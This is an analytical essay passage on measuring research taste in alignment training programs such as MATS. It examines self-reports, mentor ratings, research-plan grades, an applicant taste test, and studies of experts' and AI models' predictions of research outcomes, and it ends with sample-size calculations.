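In *Faculty Mentors', Graduate Students', and Performance-Based Assessments of Students' Research Skill Development* (2015), David Feldon and colleagues asked graduate students in science and engineering and their faculty mentors about the students' strengths and weaknesses. Independent raters also scored research proposals the students had written.

Students and mentors mostly named different strengths and weaknesses. When both mentioned the same skill, they disagreed in 44% of cases about whether it was one of the student's strengths or weaknesses, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin. Neither group's opinions reliably predicted the scores.

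This is a problem for anyone checking participants' self-reports against mentors' ratings. A mentor who disagrees with a participant isn't necessarily right, and when they agree, both may be relying on the same impression. MATS could repeat the comparison fairly easily, since participants already write a research plan that other people grade.

But a written proposal can show whether the question is clear and the test makes sense, not whether the student will notice a suspicious result two months later or give up a favorite idea. A mentor may have seen how the student handles those situations, so a mentor who disagrees with the scores isn't necessarily wrong. However, MATS mentors work with participants for much less time than most doctoral supervisors do, usually on one project, so they see fewer of the participants' choices.

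In *Undergraduate Research Experiences*, Marcia Linn and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of undergraduate research programs. Students generally rated the programs highly, but more than half of the studies relied on surveys or interviews in which students described their own gains. The reviewers considered the evidence weak for many of the claimed benefits.

Alignment programs depend on self-reports in much the same way, and collecting more of them wouldn't solve the problem. If people who enjoyed a program overstate their improvement by a point on average, a survey of 1,000 of them will be wrong by about as much as a survey of 50, though it will look more precise. The review is much weaker evidence about how much MATS participants improve, because many undergraduates help with a project someone else designed, while MATS participants are more experienced, work full-time and often make at least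 some of the decisions themselves.

### What makes a report more credible

A report is easier to believe when it describes a particular decision. "My mentor improved my taste" could be true of almost anyone, but a participant who says she dropped an experiment after her mentor asked about a missing comparison is probably remembering an event. Even a detailed report can leave out what influenced the person, however. A psychology professor in Maier's experiment described picturing monkeys swinging from trees just as the solution came to him. He may well have done so, but he didn't mention the swinging cord.

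It also helps if the person wrote the report soon after the event, before later successes and failures changed how they remembered it. But someone who writes on the same day can't know whether the lesson will last. The best evidence would therefore be an early note and a later account by the same person, which readers could compare.

Some people say things that don't benefit them. Bailey praised a program that had turned him down, and Turner criticized work that had made his reputation. This makes deliberate flattery unlikely, but Maier's participants had nothing to gain either and were still wrong. Admitting a mistake may also carry little risk for alignment researchers, since many of them admire people who do it. An unexpected cause can be informative because the person reporting it is less likely to be just repeating a common belief about how researchers improve. Few outsiders, for example,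 would guess that a participant in a research program most needed to hear that they were short of sleep.

A witness can confirm what happened and in what order, as Kwa's teammates did when they described the same communication problems at MIRI. Witnesses are less useful for confirming a cause, because they may share the speaker's beliefs about what helps people learn. In the job-applicant experiment, the outsiders agreed closely with the participants even when both were wrong.

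Changed behavior is probably the most useful sign, especially if it continues after the mentor leaves. Suppose a participant tells her mentor that a new training method makes a language model more honest. A teammate asks to read some of the model's replies, and they find that half stop mid-sentence. That evening she writes in her log that the result was wrong and that she had never looked at the replies. The teammate remembers the conversation. Four months later, her notes from a different job show that she reads 20 replies before calculating any score.

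Her account of what changed would be believable, and most researchers would agree that the new habit is an improvement. If the conversation had instead persuaded her to give up honesty research for another topic, the same log, witness and later behavior could show just as clearly why she switched, but not whether the new topic was a better choice.

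## Attempts to measure research taste directly

Other people can try to judge whether a researcher chose well. MATS has asked mentors to rate participants and alumni to grade participants' research plans, and in 2026 it offered applicants a test of research taste. Separately, machine learning researchers have tested whether experts can predict which of two ideas will work. The advantage of this approach is that the predictions can be checked against experimental results.

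### Mentors' ratings

In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors to rate, on a ten-point scale, how well each participant could "independently iterate on research direction". A 7 meant the participant typically found and pursued fruitful directions alone. Rocket and colleagues report an average of 7.1, which, taken literally, means mentors thought the average participant could already choose directions without them.

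The following winter, mentors rated participants once, halfway through the program, and the average for taste was 7.2. The two averages are similar, but the scale had probably changed. In the winter version that Rocket and colleagues print for participants' self-ratings, an 8 means typically finding fruitful directions. If mentors followed the descriptions, they placed the average winter participant below a level that the average summer participant had reached. But they may have ignored the descriptions and given about a 7 to anyone who was doing well, in which case the averages would be similar regardless of participants' ability.

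*MATS fellow selection* reports that mentors' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four programs from summer 2024 to early 2026. Participants may have been equally good each time, but mentors may well have compared them with what they had come to expect from MATS. In that case, the average would stay near 7 even if the program became much better at teaching.

A single rating also cannot show a gain, since a participant rated 7 in the fifth week may have arrived as a 4 or as a 7. A second rating in the tenth week would help, though a mentor who has spent two months teaching her may be reluctant to lower her rating.

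In the winter program, mentors tended to rate participants higher than participants rated themselves. Rocket and colleagues compared each mentor's halfway rating with the average of the participant's own ratings from the start and end. A participant who gave herself a 5 in January and a 7 in March therefore counted as a 6 at the halfway point, even if she had made most of her progress by then. Rocket and colleagues specifically mention disagreement about technical depth and breadth of knowledge, so the gap between ratings of taste is less clear. Mentors may be generous to people they selected, or participants may be hard on themselves because they work beside strong peers.

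Mentors also use the numbers differently. In the summer retrospective, MATS reported that mentors gave 94% of participants at least a 7 when asked how strongly they supported the research continuing. A commenter objected that a 7 or 8 often means neutral, and MATS replied that 28% of the ratings were nines and 18% were tens. A later comment added that people tend to inflate such scores. But the mentor who felt bad about giving nines and tens had given sevens and eights to people they found exciting, so readers can't tell whether a particular 7 reflects politeness or enthusiasm.

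In winter, mentors also judged that 43 of the 56 participants they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, that 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and that nine could found a research organization. MATS could compare these judgments with what participants went on to do, but it had asked what they could achieve "if they wanted to", so a participant's failure to publish wouldn't prove the mentor wrong.

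### Four ratings that rise and fall together

In later programs, MATS analyzed mentors' ratings of participants' skill in their specialty, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. None of these is called research taste. Research execution is probably the closest, although someone can execute a badly chosen project very well.

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines ratings of between 76 and 106 participants in each program from summer 2024 to early 2026. It finds the weighted average of the four ratings that captures the most variation between participants. This average would capture about 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated, and 100% if each participant stood equally high on all four. It captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in the programs studied. If every pair of ratings were equally correlated, these figures would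 correspond to correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59.

MATS attributes this to a halo effect, the tendency of a rater's overall impression of someone to influence their rating of each quality. A mentor impressed by a participant's code may also give high marks for knowledge of AI safety without having discussed it much. If so, mentors' ratings of taste would mostly reflect their general opinion of the participant.

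However, the skills may develop together. Someone who has worked in the field for two years has probably read more, run more experiments and thought harder about why the work matters than someone who has just arrived from another field. An honest mentor would then rate the experienced participant higher on every skill.

Differences in how strictly mentors rate could also produce the pattern. If one mentor gives ratings a point higher than another's on every question, all four ratings will rise and fall together across the program, even if each mentor distinguishes the four skills. MATS could reduce this problem by comparing each participant only with others who had the same mentor, but many mentors have only a few participants.

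Comparing two mentors' ratings of the same participant would better separate these explanations. If the skills go together, one mentor's rating of the participant's knowledge should predict both mentors' ratings of their execution about equally well. If there is a halo effect, it should predict that mentor's own execution rating much better than the other mentor's. Some MATS participants had more than one evaluation, but MATS averaged these before the analysis.

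The ratings also contain more than an overall impression. In MATS's table, a second pattern, unrelated to the first, accounts for another 21% to 23% of the variation. MATS advises against interpreting this pattern, but its written summary gives the share as only 10% to 15%. The table's figures are nearly as large as the share one rating would contribute if it were unrelated to the others, so mentors seem to distinguish something, perhaps technical ability from motivation.

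Mentors' ratings are hard to predict from applications. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, facts such as education and programming scores explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one program, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after. The summary puts the figure below 25%, which is true of only one of the three. The two higher figures are somewhat inflated, because the analysis used at least seven facts about only 67 and 55 people, and seven unrelated facts would explain 11% to 13% by chance. Most of the variation therefore comes from something applications don't reveal. This could be research judgment, but it could equally be the project, the relationship with the mentor or the mentor's standards.

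### Grades for research plans

MATS also has reviewers grade the research plans participants write during the program. These reviewers did not choose the participants and don't need the projects to succeed, so they should be less subject to a mentor's biases. If plan grades and mentor ratings both measured research judgment, the participants with the best plans should usually have high ratings from their mentors.

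The two measures were only weakly correlated. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports a correlation of 0.23 among 72 participants in the winter 2024-25 program, 0.11 among 98 the following summer, and 0.06 among 86 in early 2026. Two unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.23 among 72 people about one time in 20. MATS describes the correlation as decreasing, but differences of this size between programs could easily be due to chance.

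Noise alone would cause some disagreement between the plan grades and the mentors' ratings. If half the variation in each were noise, they would correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measured the same ability. The actual correlations are well below that, so either the grades and ratings are noisier than this or they measure mostly different things.

MATS considers both possibilities. The scoring scheme for plans changed between programs, and the early 2026 version may have rewarded explaining how the project would reduce risks from AI, while mentors cared more about how well participants carried out the project. Some participants also put little effort into the plan, at least in 2023, when a few mentors told them to. Similarly, Feldon found that neither graduate students nor their mentors could reliably predict the students' proposal scores.

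MATS concludes that mentors' ratings remain the better sign of how well someone did. This may be right, since mentors see months of work and reviewers see only one document. But a weak correlation between mentors' and reviewers' ratings can't show which ratings are less accurate, and mentors have more reason to like the project.

Plan grades also barely correlated with whether participants later published or how much (correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.08). This result means very little for the early 2026 program, because MATS ran the analysis in May, about two months after participants finished.

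### A taste test for applicants

For its summer 2026 program, MATS tried to measure applicants' research taste. Mentor teams in experimental fields could choose to give their applicants a two-part, scored test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. Nobody could carry out the research, so the grading scheme determined what counted as a good answer.

MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants who took the test. At least one team of mentors put 103 of them on its ranked list of people it wanted, and the other 290 were on no list. The probability that a randomly chosen listed applicant had a higher taste score than a randomly chosen unlisted one, called the AUC, was 0.634, with an uncertainty range of 0.570 to 0.694. A score unrelated to the mentors' choices would have an AUC of 0.5, so the test did better than guessing,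 but not by much.

The application score did about as well among the same people, with an AUC of 0.624. Half of that score is for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. These applicants had mostly needed a high score to get this far, so their scores varied less and were less useful for telling them apart. The score's AUC among all applicants was 0.82, according to *MATS fellow selection*, partly because the score determined who could continue.

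The taste score and the application score had a correlation of only 0.03. This could mean that taste is a separate ability that résumés don't reveal, or that the test measured something irrelevant, such as how quickly applicants guessed what the graders were looking for.

The AUC shows that mentors tended to choose applicants who did well on the test, but the test could still be irrelevant, because at least some mentors seem to have known the results when they chose. MATS says that mentors "looked past the score" of applicants suspected of misusing AI. If MATS had given every applicant a random number and told mentors that it measured research taste, mentors who believed this would have preferred applicants with high numbers, and the AUC would have been above 0.5. To show that the test predicts mentors' choices, MATS would have to hide the scores until mentors had decided.

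In three earlier programs, a commercial programming test predicted fairly well whom MATS would admit, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but its scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings, partly because most people with low scores were not admitted. The taste test could also predict who is chosen without predicting who does good research. MATS could not yet check, because the summer program had just begun and mentors had not rated anyone.

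The results by grade also raise doubts about whose judgment the test measured.

| Grade | Applicants | On a mentor's list | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% | 64.4 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% | 34.6 |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 12% | 64.2 |

The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as the top group. The simplest explanation is that an AI model can produce answers that graders consider excellent, though some of the 24 may have been strong applicants who would have done well alone. If MATS caught only half of the applicants who misused AI tools, another 24 remained in the other groups, probably many of them in the top group of 55.

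Mentors put only three of the 24 on their lists, which MATS takes as a sign that the grading system worked. The system did stop most of the applicants it caught, but if others used AI without anyone noticing, mentors may have chosen them partly for an AI model's answers. The 24 also lowered the AUC because they had high scores and poor results, so the test might look a little better without them.

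MATS also warns that the applicants who took the test had better application scores than those who didn't, and thinks this inflated the AUC. It could instead have lowered it, because the analysis compares test-takers only with each other, and choices are usually harder to predict within a group of similar people.

### Experts' predictions about research ideas

A test with factual answers doesn't require graders. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to predict which of two ideas for the same goal would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, for example. The answers came from published experiments, and the descriptions given to the researchers left out the results.

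The 25 researchers specialized in language models, and about two thirds had published on the topic assigned to them. Each of the 45 pairs went to five researchers, who spent an average of nine minutes on it. Wen and colleagues counted the majority opinion as the group's answer. It was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as random guessing. With only 45 pairs, the group's true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

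Some experts may still have been good at this. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best of the five for each topic, accuracy rose to 60%. This isn't evidence of skill, because they used the same pairs to choose the best expert and to measure that expert's accuracy. If five people tossed a coin for each of nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average.

The experts also agreed with each other only a little more than they would have by guessing. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority of their group 75% of the time. Five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's answer counts toward that majority.

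The outcomes were at least partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and it was right about 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. The 45 pairs were apparently harder than most, so experts might have done better on the full set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar accuracy, 77.1%, for a much smaller model that predicted results on individual benchmarks. The paper mainly compared this model with another AI model, GPT-5, which got 61.1%.

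These models learned from thousands of comparisons with known answers, which fits Nanda's view that people develop taste slowly because they see few results. A participant who runs 25 experiments in a ten-week program would need 240 programs to see 6,000 results, though they would also see many others by reading papers.

The experts' poor performance is a reason to be careful with any test that treats expert opinion as the right answer. Mentors who judge several project ideas in an hour may also judge poorly, so trainees who learn to predict those judgments may not be learning which ideas work. But the experts had only two written summaries, while a mentor usually works in a narrower area than they did, knows the trainee's data, and can suggest a quick experiment before deciding.

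Predicting results is also only one part of research judgment. A researcher could predict every result correctly and still choose questions whose answers don't matter. In safety research especially, an experiment can be worth running because an unlikely result would be alarming.

### Ratings of ideas before and after the work

Reviewers of research plans and project proposals usually rate how promising each idea is, without comparing it with another. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such ratings still hold after the ideas are carried out. They took 43 ideas that experts had already rated, some written by researchers and some by an AI model, and assigned them at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or an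 AI model had proposed the idea.

The average ratings, on a ten-point scale, changed as follows:

| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, experts clearly preferred the AI model's ideas. Afterward, they rated the human ideas slightly higher on average, but with 19 human and 24 AI ideas, the difference could be due to chance. Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors once they had results, and noticed weaknesses that reviewers of the original ideas had missed.

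The stable averages for human ideas don't show that experts judge those ideas well, because an average can stay the same while every individual judgment is wrong. If four ideas score 3, 4, 5 and 6 before the experiments and 6, 5, 4 and 3 afterward, the average is 4.5 both times, even though the experts ranked the ideas exactly backward. Si and colleagues report that ratings from before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases. AI ideas that had seemed more exciting tended to be rated less exciting later.

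Noise probably explains part of the weak correlation, since the ratings came from different reviewers and some researchers did better work than others. The rules also limited how much good judgment could achieve, because researchers could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. In an ordinary project, researchers who saw the method failing could modify it or stop, and MATS counts that decision as part of taste. The study therefore measured how well experts judge a fixed idea on paper, as graders of a research plan also have to do.

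### Other standards for a good choice

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of AI models, shows how a prediction can be right for uninteresting reasons. It gave six models recent papers and had them propose five small follow-up experiments for each paper. The models set a threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. Other AI systems then attempted all of the experiments, including those ranked last, and judged the results.

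The models' predictions were more accurate than a constant prediction of the average success rate. However, Kanke found no evidence that a model's top choice was better than the first experiment it had listed. Predicting results and choosing which experiments to run may therefore be different skills, at least in these models.

Whether a prediction came true also depended heavily on its threshold. Four proposals tested essentially the same hypothesis about decoding errors, and the judges considered all four results supportive. The three that predicted a difference of at least five percentage points passed, but the one that predicted at least eight failed. Rewarding participants for successful predictions could encourage them to set low thresholds or choose experiments with obvious results.

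Running the experiments that a researcher would have rejected is still a good idea, because there is no other way to know whether the choice was right. Each of Kanke's experiments had at most 45 minutes of computing time, so a training program could do the same with participants' small experiments. It could not do this with three-month projects, which involve the choices that matter most.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares research proposals with what a research community went on to publish, so none of the proposals has to be carried out. The study gave AI models the literature up to 2025 and checked how closely their proposals matched papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The method compares a large group of proposals with hundreds or thousands of papers, so it can't score one participant.

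It also treats the field's choices as the standard. Someone who finds an important question that everyone else has overlooked would score badly, although Shimi started Refine hoping to produce such people. Zhong and colleagues checked whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, and expert reviewers rated them the weakest. But AI models wrote all those proposals, and original ideas from people might fare differently.

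### How many predictions a program would need

Suppose a program used predictions like those in Wen's study to test whether participants improved, with participants judging one set of idea pairs at the start and another at the end. If their accuracy rose from 55% to 60%, how many predictions would the program need to detect the improvement?

The usual standard is to accept a false alarm one time in 20 and to detect a true improvement four times out of five, which statisticians call 80% power. These two requirements contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 to the calculation:

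predictions per sitting = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

One person who spent nine minutes on each prediction would need about 230 hours for each sitting, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. A cohort of 60 could split the predictions, making about 26 each, which would take each person around four hours at the start and four more at the end. This is feasible, but it would measure only the group's average improvement, because 26 predictions are too few to tell whether a particular participant had improved.

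The calculation also doesn't account for differences in how much people improve. If some improve a lot and others get worse, the program would need more participants to be confident that the next cohort would benefit too. If all 60 people judged the same 26 pairs at the start and a different 26 at the end, scores might rise only because the second set was easier. The program could avoid this by giving half of the participants the sets in the opposite order.

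An improvement of five points may also be too much to expect, since Wen's experts did no better than chance after years in the field. Detecting a rise from 55% to 57% would take about 9,700 predictions per sitting. Each of the 60 participants would have to make 161 of them, which would take 24 hours.

Participants could instead predict the results of their own experiments, which they have to run anyway. If 60 participants each ran 25 experiments over ten weeks, they would make about 750 predictions in each half of the program, roughly half the number needed to detect a five-point rise. But participants choose these experiments, and the experiments change as the project develops. Someone who spends the first half exploring and the second half confirming earlier results would predict results much more accurately in the second half, even if their judgment hadn't improved.
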